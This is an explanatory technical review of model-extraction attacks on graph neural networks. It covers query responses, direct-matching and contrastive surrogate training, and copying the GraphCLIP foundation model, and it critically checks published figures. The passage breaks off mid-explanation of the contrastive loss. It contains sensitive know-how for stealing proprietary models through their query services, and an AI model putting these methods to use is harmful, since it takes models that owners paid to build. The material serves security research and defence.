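# Contrastive training of surrogate graph neural networks from a target model's outputs

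## Graph neural networks, what they return, and what counts as a copy

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data in the form of a graph, which is a set of items, called nodes, and the links between them, called edges. Each node usually has a list of numbers called its features. In a network of scientific papers, the nodes are papers, the edges are citations, and the features record which words each paper contains. One part of the GNN, the encoder, uses the features and edges to compute a vector for each node, called its embedding. A small classification head can then turn the embedding into a prediction, such as the paper's subject. Businesses use GNNs to recommend products, detect fraud and predict how molecules behave.

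Good models cost money to train, so owners often keep them private and give customers only their answers. But someone who sends in a graph, records the answer for each node and trains a second model on those records may end up with a working imitation. Researchers call this model extraction, or model stealing. The original is the target model and the imitation is the surrogate. In *Model Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks*, Shen, He and colleagues (2021) carried out the first such attack on GNNs that accept new graphs. They trained the surrogate to match its output for each node to the target's answer for that node. In *Efficient Model-Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks*, Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues (2024) kept most of that set-up but used a contrastive loss, which pulls the surrogate's embedding of a node towards the target's answer for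 it and pushes it away from the embeddings of other nodes.

### Message passing

A GNN works in layers. Each layer updates every node's vector by combining it with the vectors of the node's neighbours, a step known as message passing. In the notation of Shen and colleagues, the vector of node $v$ after layer $l$ is

$$h_v^{l} = \text{AGGREGATE}\big(h_v^{l-1},\ \text{MSG}(h_v^{l-1}, h_u^{l-1})\big), \quad u \in N(v),$$

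where $N(v)$ is the set of $v$'s neighbours and $h_v^0$ is simply the node's features. MSG computes what each neighbour contributes, and AGGREGATE merges the contributions with the node's own vector. The simplest version comes from GraphSAGE, a widely used design from 2017, and takes a plain average:

$$h_v^{l} = \text{MEAN}\big(\{h_v^{l-1}\} \cup \{h_u^{l-1} : u \in N(v)\}\big).$$

A citation graph might contain three papers, A, B and C, with one citation linking A to B and another linking B to C. Each paper's features are its counts of the words "protein" and "network".

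| Paper | Features | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6, 0) | (3, 3) | (2.5, 4.5) |
| B | (0, 6) | (2, 6) | (1.67, 6) |
| C | (0, 12) | (0, 9) | (1, 7.5) |

B has two neighbours, so its first step averages three vectors: (6 + 0 + 0)/3 = 2 and (0 + 6 + 12)/3 = 6. C's first number is still 0 after one step, because C's only neighbour is B and B never uses the word "protein". After two steps it is 1, because A's mentions of the word have reached C through B, although no edge joins A and C. In general, a network with $l$ layers computes a node's output using only the information within $l$ edges of that node.

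Unlike the example, a real layer also multiplies the vectors by a matrix of weights, which training adjusts, and passes the result through a simple non-linear function. The extraction experiments often use two other designs. The Graph Attention Network (GAT) learns how much each neighbour should count. The Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN) adds up the neighbours' vectors instead of averaging them. In the example, its simplest form would give A, B and C the vectors (6, 6), (6, 18) and (0, 18) after one step.

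### Old nodes and new ones

A graph neural network's weights are not tied to particular nodes, so the same weights can process a graph created after training. A model used this way is inductive. A transductive method works on one fixed graph and cannot handle nodes added later. For example, node2vec learns a separate vector for each node. Lell and Scherp (2025) point out in *iN2V* that it needs the entire graph, including test nodes, at training time.

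Amazon's graph database, Neptune, offers both transductive and inductive prediction from one trained GNN. In transductive mode, according to AWS's *Making predictions based on evolving graph data*, the service looks up an answer that it computed at training time. In inductive mode, it collects the part of the graph around the node and runs the model on it when a prediction is requested. Inductive mode is slower, but it works for nodes and edges that were not in the training data.

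Whether a GNN is transductive or inductive determines which queries an outsider can make. A transductive model only returns outputs for nodes in its training graph, so earlier attacks on these models had to assume that the attacker's graph was part of that graph. Shen and colleagues reasonably call this assumption unrealistic. An inductive model can process new graphs, so an outsider can query it with their own.

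### Learning embeddings without labels

Labeling takes a lot of work, since somebody has to read each paper before assigning it a subject. Self-supervised learning avoids most of that work by training the encoder on a task whose answers the data already contain. In contrastive learning, the task is to recognize the same node in different versions of a graph. The usual method makes two altered copies of the graph, say by deleting some edges and blanking out some features, and computes an embedding of every node in each. Training pulls together the two embeddings of the same node, called a positive pair, and pushes apart embeddings of different nodes, called negative pairs. Without negative pairs, the encoder could match every positive pair perfectly by giving all nodes the same vector, which would make the embeddings useless. Once the encoder is trained, a modest number of labels is enough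 to train a classification head on top.

Researchers adapted this idea to graphs between about 2018 and 2021, in methods that differ in what they contrast. Deep Graph Infomax pairs each node's embedding with a summary of the whole graph, and takes its negative pairs from a scrambled version of the graph in which the features sit on the wrong nodes. GRACE compares nodes across two altered copies of the graph, with all the other nodes in both copies as negatives. GraphCL does the same with whole graphs, using other graphs as negatives. BGRL uses no negative pairs. It trains one encoder to predict the output of a second, which is a slowly updated average of the first, and in practice this keeps the embeddings from collapsing into one. Contrastive extraction is most similar to GRACE, with the target's outputs replacing one of the two copies. Since BGRL works without negative pairs, pushing embeddings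 apart may not be what makes contrastive extraction effective.

### What the attacker sends and what comes back

Nearly all of this research assumes a black-box setting, in which the attacker sees the target's inputs and outputs but doesn't know its weights, its architecture or the graph it was trained on. Commercial prediction services normally work this way. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes cloud platforms that charge by the query and show customers only the inputs and outputs. For a GNN, a query is a node and its surroundings, taken from a query graph that the attacker holds.

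The quality of the query graph makes a large difference, and the standard assumption is generous to the attacker. Shen and colleagues split each public dataset at random, giving 20% of the nodes to the owner for training, 30% to the attacker as the query graph, and the rest to testing. The attacker therefore has more nodes than the owner trained on, drawn from the same dataset. In *Dagger*, Song, Jia and Palanisamy (2026) give the attacker only 5% of the nodes and only the edges between them, which leaves many of those nodes with no neighbours.

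The target can answer in four ways. PubMed, a graph of 19,717 biomedical papers in three classes, shows how much they differ.

The target model reveals the least when it returns only a label, the name of the most likely class, for each node. With three classes, each label carries at most about 1.6 bits of information.

The next response is a two-dimensional projection, which gives the node's position on a scatter plot. Services can produce such plots with t-SNE, which reduces long vectors to two numbers while trying to keep near neighbours close together. The axes have no meaning by themselves, but the plot shows which nodes the target represents as similar. Shen and colleagues rank the projection below the two richer responses. They also rank it above the bare label, which is more debatable because only the label names the node's class.

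Class probabilities give a number for every class, such as 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, so they also show how confident the target is and which class ranked second. Embeddings reveal the most information. In the experiments of Shen and colleagues, they have 64, 128 or 256 numbers per node and come from inside the model, before the classification head discards information that isn't needed for classification.

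In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019), Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues rank the responses of classifiers in general on the same principle, from a bare label up to the raw scores behind the probabilities, and expect an attacker to do better with more information. Song and colleagues describe an exception, an early attack on GNNs by David DeFazio and Arti Ramesh in which surrogates trained on bare labels agreed with the target more often than surrogates trained on probabilities.

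### Do real services return embeddings?

Contrastive extraction works most naturally when the target returns embeddings, so it matters whether anyone sells them. Providers' own documentation supports a narrower claim than researchers tend to make. Nandakumar and Chakrabarti (2026) write in *COPYCOP* that owners often expose GNNs as embedding services, and Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2026) write in *GraphIP-Bench* that cloud providers now offer pre-trained GNNs through public endpoints.

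Several products return GNN embeddings. Neo4j's *GraphSAGE node embedding prediction* documents an endpoint that computes them for new nodes. Kumo, which Nvidia bought in 2026 according to Fortune's *Nvidia snaps up Kumo AI in latest acquisition* (2026), lets users choose predictions, embeddings or both, as described in NVIDIA's *Batch Predictions*. RelationalAI has a similar option, and AWS's *Use a trained model to generate new model artifacts* gives a command that computes node embeddings in Neptune. But Neo4j requires customers to train the model first, and NVIDIA's *kumoai.trainer* also describes a model that customers train on their own graph. Customers have little reason to steal their own models, so the risk would arise only if they opened those models to outsiders.

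*General Geospatial Inference with a Population Dynamics Foundation Model* (2024) describes a GNN that Google trained on a map of the United States, with counties and postal codes as nodes. Google Research has released the resulting embeddings as a dataset. The model belongs to Google, and outsiders receive a finished table but cannot submit a graph to the model and observe its output.

KumoRFM, a pre-trained model that customers query with their own data, may be the closest match to the setting researchers assume. NVIDIA's *kumoai.rfm* lists predictions, explanations and evaluations as the results of a query. Companies sell embeddings, and they also sell pre-trained graph models that answer queries about a customer's data. The strongest attacks in the literature assume a pre-trained graph model that returns embeddings for the customer's data, but none of this documentation clearly shows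 one.

### The graphs in the experiments

Without access to commercial systems, researchers train their own targets on a small set of public graphs. In the citation networks (Cora, Citeseer, PubMed and DBLP), the nodes are papers, the edges are citations, and the task is to predict each paper's field. In the co-author networks, such as Coauthor Physics, the nodes are researchers, the features are keywords from their papers, and the edges join co-authors. In the co-purchase networks, Amazon Photo and Amazon Computers, the nodes are products, the features come from customer reviews, and the edges join products that people buy together. Another graph, ACM, links papers that share an author.

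Connected nodes in these graphs tend to share a label, a property called homophily. In the four graphs that Song and colleagues measured, between 79% and 92% of a typical node's neighbours belong to its own class. This makes classification easier for any GNN, because averaging over a node's neighbours mostly means averaging over nodes of the same class. Zhao and colleagues add two graphs with low homophily, but most of the published results come from graphs with high homophily.

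### Accuracy and fidelity

Whether a surrogate is a good copy depends on why someone wants it. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish two aims. In theft, the attacker wants a model that does the target's job, without paying for the data and the training. In reconnaissance, the attacker wants a model that behaves like the target, including its mistakes, in order to study it and prepare a further attack. For example, a fraudster trying to evade a bank's detection system needs to know what that system misses, so a better detector would not help.

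Each aim has its own measure. Over $n$ test nodes, with true labels $y_v$, target predictions $\hat{y}_v^T$ and surrogate predictions $\hat{y}_v^S$,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{v} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_v^S = y_v], \qquad \text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{v} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_v^S = \hat{y}_v^T],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Accuracy compares the surrogate with the truth, and fidelity compares it with the target. Suppose ten bank accounts, each either fraudulent (F) or honest (H):

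| Account | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | F | F | H | H | F | H | F | H | F | H |
| Target | F | F | H | H | F | H | H | F | H | F |
| Surrogate | H | H | F | H | F | H | F | H | F | H |

The target classifies the first six of the ten accounts correctly and the surrogate the last seven, so their accuracies are 60% and 70%. They agree only on accounts 4, 5 and 6, so fidelity is 30%. A thief would be content with this surrogate because it is the more accurate detector. But it would badly mislead the fraudster, because the target misses the fraud in accounts 7 and 9 and the surrogate catches both.

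The example is deliberately extreme. If the target has accuracy $a_T$ and the surrogate has accuracy $a_S$, both are right on at least a fraction $a_T + a_S - 1$ of the nodes, so fidelity cannot be lower than that. It also cannot exceed $1 - |a_T - a_S|$, because the two models disagree wherever exactly one of them is right. For the ten accounts, the limits are 30% and 90%, and the surrogate's fidelity is at the lower limit.

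Two models that have both learned the same task well will agree most of the time. One of the targets that Shen and colleagues trained, a GIN on PubMed, reached an accuracy of 0.924, and their surrogate, trained on its embeddings, reached 0.877. Any model with the surrogate's accuracy would have a fidelity between 0.801 and 0.953, even if its maker had never queried the target. The surrogate's fidelity was 0.906, well above the minimum, but a reader who saw only "90% agreement with the target" would probably attribute far more of that agreement to the extraction than the figure can prove.

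Randomness in training, from the starting weights and the order of the examples, also limits how high fidelity can go. Jagielski and colleagues measured this effect on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, by repeatedly training surrogates on the same outputs from one target. When the random choices were left to vary, fidelity was 93.4% on ordinary test pictures, 67.1% on pictures altered to fool the target, and 60.2% on random noise. Reconnaissance in the strict sense requires agreement on every input, but fidelity figures for GNNs generally come from test nodes in the same dataset as the query graph, where agreement is easiest.

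## Training a surrogate by matching the target's answers directly

The simplest way to copy a target model is to treat its answers as correct and train a surrogate to match them as closely as possible on each node. This method, called direct matching, is the baseline for contrastive extraction, whose added complexity is justified only if it performs better.

"Direct" describes the loss, which compares the surrogate's output for each node with the target's answer for that node and sums the results. The surrogate is still a GNN, so its output for a node also depends on the node's neighbours.

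### The early attacks

DeFazio and Ramesh (2019), in *Adversarial Model Extraction on Graph Neural Networks*, attacked a graph convolutional network (GCN), an early design that averages over neighbours with fixed weights. Their attacker controlled one node and everything within two edges of it, about 46 nodes on average in Cora. The attacker rewrote the features and edges of this patch many times and recorded the class probabilities that the target returned each time. The surrogate then minimised the cross-entropy

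$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{v}\sum_{c} f(v)_c \,\ln g(v)_c,$$

where $f(v)_c$ is the probability that the target gives to class $c$ for node $v$, and $g(v)_c$ is the surrogate's. If the target returns 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and the surrogate returns 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, the node adds 0.774 to the loss. The least it could add is 0.746, which happens when the two sets of probabilities are equal.

With 70 versions of the patch, fidelity on Cora averaged 77% over ten starting nodes. DeFazio and Ramesh were surprised that bare labels worked better than probabilities, as mentioned in the previous section. This may be because fidelity counts only the top class, so matching the target's second most likely class does not raise it. They also tried adding the true labels to the loss, but fidelity did not improve.

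*Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes seven attacks on GCNs that return only labels. The attacks differ in whether the attacker knows some nodes' features, the edges around them, or a separate "shadow" graph from the same domain. An attacker with features and edges but no shadow graph fills in neighbours' unknown features by averaging the known ones. This attack reached 85% to 90% fidelity on Cora, Citeseer and PubMed.

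One of the seven attacks never queries the target. It trains a model on the shadow graph and that graph's true labels, and this model agreed with the target on 79% of test nodes in Cora, 71% in Citeseer and 82% in PubMed. When Wu and colleagues added the target's answers for some of its own nodes, agreement was 79%, 74% and 84%. Shen and colleagues compare their own PubMed fidelities of 0.90 to 0.92 with the 82% and conclude that querying the target helps a great deal. But their targets were over 90% accurate, while the target in the no-query attack was about 81% accurate, and accurate models agree with each other more often anyway. Wu and colleagues' own experiments, which hold the target fixed, show a much smaller benefit from querying.

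Later work has reduced what the attacker needs. *Unveiling the Secrets without Data* (Zhuang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) presented StealGNN, which needs no data resembling the target's training graph, and reported success on four benchmark graphs. In *Query-Based Model Extraction Attack on GCN*, Syed, Khalil and colleagues (2025) returned to the problem of unknown neighbours and trained a module to fill in the neighbours' features. They achieved 85% to 90% fidelity, in the range that Wu and colleagues had reached with plain averages.

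### Fitting the encoder, then the head

Contrastive extraction modifies a four-step method that Shen and colleagues posted in 2021 and published at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2022.

The attacker first queries the target with every node of the query graph and stacks the responses into a matrix $R$, with one row per node. A row may be an embedding, a set of class probabilities or the two coordinates of a projection.

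Next, the attacker trains the surrogate's encoder so that its output $\hat{h}_v$ for each node is close to the target's response $r_v$. Over the $n_Q$ nodes of the query graph, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_R = \frac{1}{n_Q}\,\lVert \hat{H}_Q - R \rVert_{2,1} = \frac{1}{n_Q}\sum_{v} \lVert \hat{h}_v - r_v \rVert_2 .$$

Shen and colleagues call this the root-mean-square error (RMSE). As written, it is the average straight-line distance between the two vectors. A true root-mean-square squares the distances before averaging, which gives large errors more weight. If the distances for two nodes are 1 and 7, the average is 4 and the root-mean-square is 5. Shen and colleagues apply the same loss to all three kinds of response, including class probabilities, for which cross-entropy is the usual choice.

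The third step is to freeze the encoder, so that nothing later can change its weights. An encoder that imitates embeddings cannot yet classify anything, because the numbers in an embedding don't name a class. So in the fourth step the attacker trains a small classification head, $O$, on the frozen encoder's output. Here the loss is a cross-entropy,

$$\mathcal{L}_P = -\frac{1}{n_Q}\sum_{v}\sum_{i} c_{v,i}\,\log O(\hat{h}_v)_i ,$$

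where $c_{v,i}$ is 1 if $i$ is the true class of node $v$ and 0 otherwise.

These are true labels and did not come from the target. Shen and colleagues assume that the attacker already has them for the whole query graph. Because that graph is larger than the owner's training set, the attacker has 50% more labels than the owner. The attacker could use them to train a classifier without the target, so the surrogate's accuracy is weak evidence of theft.

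Using true labels also makes the method better suited to theft than to reconnaissance. If the target regularly confuses two classes, its embeddings may still separate them slightly, and a head trained on true labels will learn to tell them apart. The surrogate is then more accurate than the target but less useful for predicting the target's mistakes. An attacker who receives class probabilities could avoid this by training the head on the target's predicted classes, but the published method uses true labels in this case too.

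### When the edges are missing

Shen and colleagues call an attack Type I if the attacker knows the edges of the query graph and Type II if the attacker has only the nodes and their features. For example, someone who has collected profiles from a social network that hides friendships could only mount a Type II attack. A GNN needs edges, so a Type II attacker has to construct them before querying the target.

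The attacker first builds a nearest-neighbour graph by joining each node to the 24 nodes with the most similar features, then refines it with Iterative Deep Graph Learning (IDGL). IDGL trains a GNN on the current graph, uses the new embeddings to recompute which nodes are similar, redraws the edges, and repeats. Its loss combines node classification error with terms that control how smooth, connected and sparse the graph is. The attacker does all of this locally, then sends the constructed graph to the target and continues as in Type I.

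On Citeseer, with a GAT as the target and embeddings as the response, surrogates reached an accuracy of 0.411 with random edges, 0.737 with the nearest-neighbour graph and 0.879 with IDGL, compared with 0.877 with the real edges. The random and nearest-neighbour graphs averaged 24 neighbours per node, while the real graph averages fewer than three. A sparser nearest-neighbour graph might have come closer to the accuracy of the real edges.

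Shen and colleagues suggest that invented edges do as well as real ones because real graphs contain noise and IDGL fits its edges to the task. The true labels probably matter too, because IDGL uses them to measure classification error. Joining nodes of the same class reduces that error, so the learned graph may well have higher homophily than the real one. *Model Extraction Without Graphs Structure* (2025) identifies homophily as the main factor in whether an attack without edges succeeds. That makes sense, since joining similar nodes is a good guess only where similar nodes connect in the real graph.

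### How good the copies were

Shen and colleagues tested GIN, GAT and GraphSAGE targets on six graphs, running each combination five times. Their results for a GraphSAGE surrogate on PubMed are below, with accuracy first and fidelity second.

| Target (its accuracy) | Response | Type I | Type II |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIN (0.924) | Projection | 0.823 / 0.846 | 0.836 / 0.862 |
| | Probabilities | 0.875 / 0.903 | 0.878 / 0.908 |
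| | Embedding | 0.877 / 0.906 | 0.879 / 0.910 |
| GAT (0.905) | Projection | 0.743 / 0.733 | 0.739 / 0.738 |
| | Probabilities | 0.869 / 0.898 | 0.867 / 0.897 |
| | Embedding | 0.875 / 0.905 | 0.875 / 0.905 |
| GraphSAGE (0.909) | Projection | 0.844 / 0.888 | 0.850 / 0.893 |
| | Probabilities | 0.871 / 0.924 | 0.872 / 0.928 |
| | Embedding | 0.881 / 0.941 | 0.881 / 0.941 |

Surrogates trained to match the target's embeddings or probabilities come within five points of its accuracy. They do not need to share the target's design, although fidelity is highest in these results when they do.

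Embeddings are hardly better than probabilities, even though they contain far more numbers per node. Across six graphs and three targets, embeddings gave the more accurate Type I surrogate in 10 of the 18 cases and probabilities in 6, with 2 ties. Either the extra numbers hold little that helps with classification, or direct matching uses them poorly. A contrastive loss could help only if the second explanation is right.

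Surrogates trained on projections do worse, partly because the attack requires the encoder's output to be the same length as the response. The encoder must therefore reduce its information about each node to two numbers before passing it to the head, which makes it hard to distinguish many classes. For all three targets, using projections instead of embeddings reduced accuracy most on Amazon Photo and Citeseer, the graphs with the most classes (eight and six).

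Shen and colleagues also found that surrogates' accuracy and fidelity were strongly correlated (0.957 to 0.988) in Type I attacks. They suggest that an attacker who wants fidelity can aim for accuracy, which is easier to check. Much of this correlation is arithmetic, because two models' accuracies limit how often they can disagree. It doesn't show that the surrogate shares the target's mistakes, which reconnaissance requires.

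The figures in the table are probably too high. Podhajski and colleagues found that the released code for these experiments drew its test nodes from the whole dataset, so some had already appeared in the target's training set or in the query graph. They repeated the experiments with separate test nodes, and all eighteen targets scored lower, by between 1 and 10 points. The GIN target on PubMed dropped from 0.924 to 0.844. The GraphSAGE surrogate trained on its embeddings dropped only from 0.877 to 0.846, with a fidelity of 0.911. The surrogate was now slightly more accurate than the target, which is less surprising given that it had more labels.

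Type II attacks also look less dependable in the repeat. With a GIN target, a GraphSAGE surrogate and embeddings, replacing the real edges with inferred ones raised fidelity from 0.762 to 0.818 on DBLP, but lowered it from 0.911 to 0.864 on PubMed and from 0.809 to 0.463 on Amazon Photo. There was some sign of this in Shen and colleagues' own results for Amazon Photo, where the accuracy of the corresponding Type II surrogate varied by about 11 points from run to run.

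### Copying a graph foundation model

A graph foundation model is a large model trained on many graphs so that it can handle new ones without further training. In *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models*, Xu, Qian and colleagues (2025) attacked the publicly released version of one such model, GraphCLIP. They copied it by direct matching, although GraphCLIP itself was trained contrastively.

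GraphCLIP pairs pieces of graphs with written summaries and trains a graph encoder to place each piece close to its own summary and far from the others. Its text encoder is an existing language model, which is left unchanged. To classify a node in a new graph, a user writes a sentence for each class, such as "a paper about deep learning", and picks the class whose sentence has the embedding closest to the node's. This zero-shot classification needs no labelled examples from the new graph.

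The attacker in this study can query the graph encoder and see its embeddings, and already has the text encoder, on the assumption that it is public. The attacker doesn't have the summaries, which are costly to produce and which owners usually keep private. The surrogate $g_S$ learns from the target $g_T$ through one loss, the summed squared error

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_{i} \lVert g_S(v_i) - g_T(v_i) \rVert_2^2 ,$$

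after scaling every embedding to length one. There is no classification head to train, so the attack uses no true labels. This makes it a cleaner test of direct matching than the experiments of Shen and colleagues, because whatever the surrogate learns about classes has to come from the target or from the text encoder.

Xu and colleagues queried GraphCLIP with the five graphs used to train it and tested three kinds of surrogate on seven other graphs. One kind was a smaller version of GraphCLIP's design, a graph transformer, in which a node can use information from nodes it shares no edge with. The accuracies and fidelities here are averages over the seven test graphs.

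| Model | Parameters | Training time | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCLIP (target) | 128 million | 56 hours | 62.4% | – |
| Small graph transformer | 11.1 million | 5 minutes | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| GAT | 2.9 million | 2.3 minutes | 62.0% | 83.0% |
| GCN | 0.95 million | 1.8 minutes | 61.8% | 80.2% |

The study reports, as its main result, that an attacker can use a GAT to copy the model in 0.07% of the model's training time and lose an average of only 0.0015 in accuracy. The time is correct, but the paper's accuracies for the seven graphs give an average loss of 0.0044. That is still small, partly because gains on some graphs offset losses on others. The GAT was 3.6 points more accurate than GraphCLIP on Cora and 5.3 points less accurate on Books-History, a graph of Amazon books. It also disagreed with GraphCLIP on about one node in six. Of the three surrogates, the graph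 transformer agreed with GraphCLIP most often but was the least accurate, so accuracy would have been a poor guide to fidelity here.

The surrogate keeps the zero-shot ability because that ability depends only on where the graph encoder places a node. If GraphCLIP puts a paper close to the sentence "a paper about deep learning" and the surrogate puts it in almost the same place, the surrogate's embedding will be close to that sentence too. The attacker doesn't need the summaries that were used to teach GraphCLIP where each node should go, because GraphCLIP's answers already give those positions.

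Xu and colleagues turn this into a lemma with two assumptions. The first is that the surrogate's embedding of every queried node is within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of the target's. The second is that every new node is within $\varepsilon$ of some queried node, according to both models. For any new node $v$ there is then a queried node $\tilde{v}$ such that

$$\lVert g_S(v) - g_T(v) \rVert \le \lVert g_S(v) - g_S(\tilde v) \rVert + \lVert g_S(\tilde v) - g_T(\tilde v) \rVert + \lVert g_T(\tilde v) - g_T(v) \rVert < 3\varepsilon .$$

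Each class sentence's embedding also has length one, so any two are at most 2 apart. So if the surrogate picks a different class from the target, it scores its own choice less than $6\varepsilon$ above the target's. The two models therefore agree whenever the surrogate's first choice leads every other class by at least $6\varepsilon$.

The proof is sound, but it supports a weaker conclusion than Xu and colleagues draw from it. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.02, the first choice needs a lead of 0.12, on a scale where a perfect match scores 1. Similar classes may well be closer together than that. Xu and colleagues claim near-perfect agreement on unseen graphs, but their surrogates agreed with the target on 80% to 86% of nodes.

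The second assumption can also fail badly. When Xu and colleagues queried GraphCLIP only with a graph of Reddit users, the GCN surrogate agreed with it on 93% of nodes in an Instagram graph but only 37% in Cora, because data about Reddit users contains little information about how to classify scientific papers.

A further experiment gave the attacker the features of only 10% of the nodes in four of the query graphs and 1% in the fifth. Averages of nearby nodes' features replaced the missing ones. The graph transformer's average fidelity rose from 85.8% to 90.4%. Xu and colleagues do not explain why less information produced a better copy, but the increase suggests that the main experiment had not reached the highest fidelity direct matching can achieve.

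They write out a contrastive loss that would pull the surrogate's embedding of a node towards the embedding of the node's written summary, and show how to add it to the squared error. They don't test it, because the attacker has no summaries and contrastive training takes a lot of computation. The study therefore shows that an attacker can copy a contrastively trained model without contrastive training, but not whether adding a contrastive loss would help. Podhajski and colleagues' contrastive extraction pairs nodes with the target's responses instead of summaries, so the lack of summaries would not be a reason to leave it out.

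### What a node-by-node loss leaves unused

Podhajski and colleagues argue that direct matching wastes much of what the target returns. It compares the surrogate's output for each node only with the target's answer for that node, and ignores how the node relates to other nodes. It also trains on a single version of each node, although the attacker can run the surrogate on any number of altered versions without querying the target again.

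The complaint about relations is wrong if it means that information is missing. An attacker who has the embeddings of two nodes can calculate the distance between them, and a surrogate that reproduces both embeddings exactly reproduces that distance as well. For an imperfect surrogate, the error in the distance is limited by the errors in the two embeddings:

$$\Big|\, \lVert \hat h_u - \hat h_v \rVert - \lVert r_u - r_v \rVert \,\Big| \;\le\; \lVert \hat h_u - r_u \rVert + \lVert \hat h_v - r_v \rVert .$$

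Direct matching ignores the direction of its errors. Suppose the target places two nodes of different classes at 0 and 1 on a line. One surrogate places them at 0.4 and 1.4, and another at 0.4 and 0.6. Every node is off by 0.4, so the loss is the same. But the first surrogate keeps the nodes one unit apart, and a head trained afterwards can easily correct for the shift, while the second places them only 0.2 apart, which makes them harder to separate. A loss that pushes different nodes apart would be lower for the first surrogate.

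When the target returns full embeddings, the reason to use a contrastive loss is that it may produce a better imperfect copy. The choice of loss matters less if the surrogate has enough capacity and queries to drive its errors towards zero. It could matter a good deal if the surrogate is small or queries are few, because the errors then stay large.

The case for a relational loss is stronger when the target returns projections. Direct matching makes the surrogate reproduce the exact coordinates of a t-SNE plot, even though rotating the plot would leave every distance unchanged. The useful part of the answer is the relations between nodes, so a loss based on them would suit the data better.

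The attacker doesn't have the target's answers for the altered versions. The attacker knows what the target returned for a node with all its edges, but can only guess what it would return with one edge removed. Podhajski and colleagues assume the answer would be much the same, so they reuse the original response. This gives the surrogate more training examples, but what they add comes from the assumption rather than from the target.

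The assumption can be false. In the citation example from the previous section, paper A has features (6, 0), and its vector after one step is (3, 3) because its only neighbour is B. If the attacker deletes that edge, a one-layer target would return (6, 0) for A, so a surrogate that learns to return (3, 3) for the altered graph is learning the wrong output. For a node with fifty similar neighbours, removing one edge would change very little, and the assumption would be reasonable.

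Training on altered graphs doesn't require a contrastive loss. An attacker could feed the altered graph to the surrogate and still use squared error to match the target's response to the original graph. If a method changes both the loss and the training graphs and beats direct matching, the improvement could come from either change.

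## Training a surrogate with a contrastive loss

Contrastive extraction began with image encoders, which turn a picture into an embedding. In 2022 three groups published attacks on these encoders, each trying to improve on matching the target's embedding of one picture at a time. One group changed the training pictures, one changed the loss, and one changed both. Their results help separate the effects of two changes that the later attack on graphs combines.

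### Three attacks on image encoders

*StolenEncoder* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2022) kept a direct loss but also trained the surrogate on altered pictures, such as flipped or recoloured ones, reusing the target's output for the original. The paper argued that matching outputs on the original pictures alone gives a poor copy because an attacker usually has few pictures. With 2,500 queries, adding the altered pictures raised the accuracy of a traffic-sign classifier built on the surrogate from 51.5% to 79.2%. Querying the target for the altered pictures as well took 252,500 queries and gave 79.1%. Plain matching was a weak baseline, though, since an encoder trained on the same 2,500 pictures without querying the target reached 71.4%.

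They also copied a commercial image-embedding service, sold by Clarifai, for $16 in query fees. Classifiers built on the copy kept at least 95% of the accuracy of classifiers built on the original. Researchers on graphs have not tested a commercial service.

Sha, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can't Steal?*, objected that direct matching treats each picture alone, although the embeddings of other pictures could serve as anchors for it. Their attack, Cont-Steal, combines a contrastive loss with altered pictures, and in one test it raised accuracy from 0.457 to 0.714. It needs many queries because it sends the target a newly altered copy of every picture on each pass through the data, so a hundred passes over 2,500 pictures take 250,000 queries.

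Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues (2022) compared losses in *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction*, mostly without altering the images. They pointed out that squared error compares only two embeddings of the same image, while a contrastive loss also uses the distances between embeddings of different images. They copied an encoder trained on the ImageNet photo dataset and tested the copies on a task with 100 classes. With 200,000 queries, squared error gave 22.6% accuracy and InfoNCE, the standard contrastive loss, gave 53.4%, compared with 71.5% for the target.

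Dziedzic and colleagues conclude that squared error tends to be better when queries are few, but their results only partly support this. With 50,000 queries from CIFAR10, squared error did better on two tasks and worse on three, and with the same number from ImageNet it did worse on all five.

Sha and colleagues later compared the methods on one target encoder, using surrogates trained on a different set of pictures from the target's.

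| Attack | Altered pictures | Negative pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct matching | No | None | 0.500 |
| StolenEncoder | Yes | None | 0.767 |
| InfoNCE | No | Across models | 0.797 |
| Cont-Steal | Yes | Across models and within the surrogate | 0.828 |

Either change alone produced most of the improvement, and combining them added only a few more points, so the contrastive loss may have contributed much less than the total gain.

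### The loss, term by term

Podhajski and colleagues drew on all three attacks. They kept the four steps of Shen and colleagues' method but replaced the encoder's loss and ran the surrogate on altered copies of the query graph. As in StolenEncoder, the attacker queries the target only once per node.

Let $R$ be the target's stored responses and $H_S$ the surrogate's embeddings of the nodes in the altered graph. Both pass through the same projection head $g$, a single layer with 128 outputs, which gives $t = g(R)$ and $s = g(H_S)$. The loss is

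$$\mathcal{J} = -\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\ell_i(t,s) + \ell_i(s,t)\big],$$

$$\ell_i(x,y) = \log \frac{E(x_i,y_i)}{\sum_{k} E(x_i,y_k) + \sum_{k\neq i} E(y_i,y_k)}, \qquad E(a,b) = \exp\big(c(a,b)/\tau\big) .$$

Here $c$ is cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Lowering the temperature $\tau$ magnifies differences in similarity.

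The numerator contains the positive pair, which is the target's response and the surrogate's embedding for node $i$. The first sum in the denominator contains this pair and the negative pairs between node $i$ in one model and every other node in the other model. The second sum contains negative pairs within one model. So $\ell_i$ is the logarithm of the positive pair's share of the denominator. It would be 0 if the positive pair were the whole denominator, and it becomes more negative as the share shrinks.

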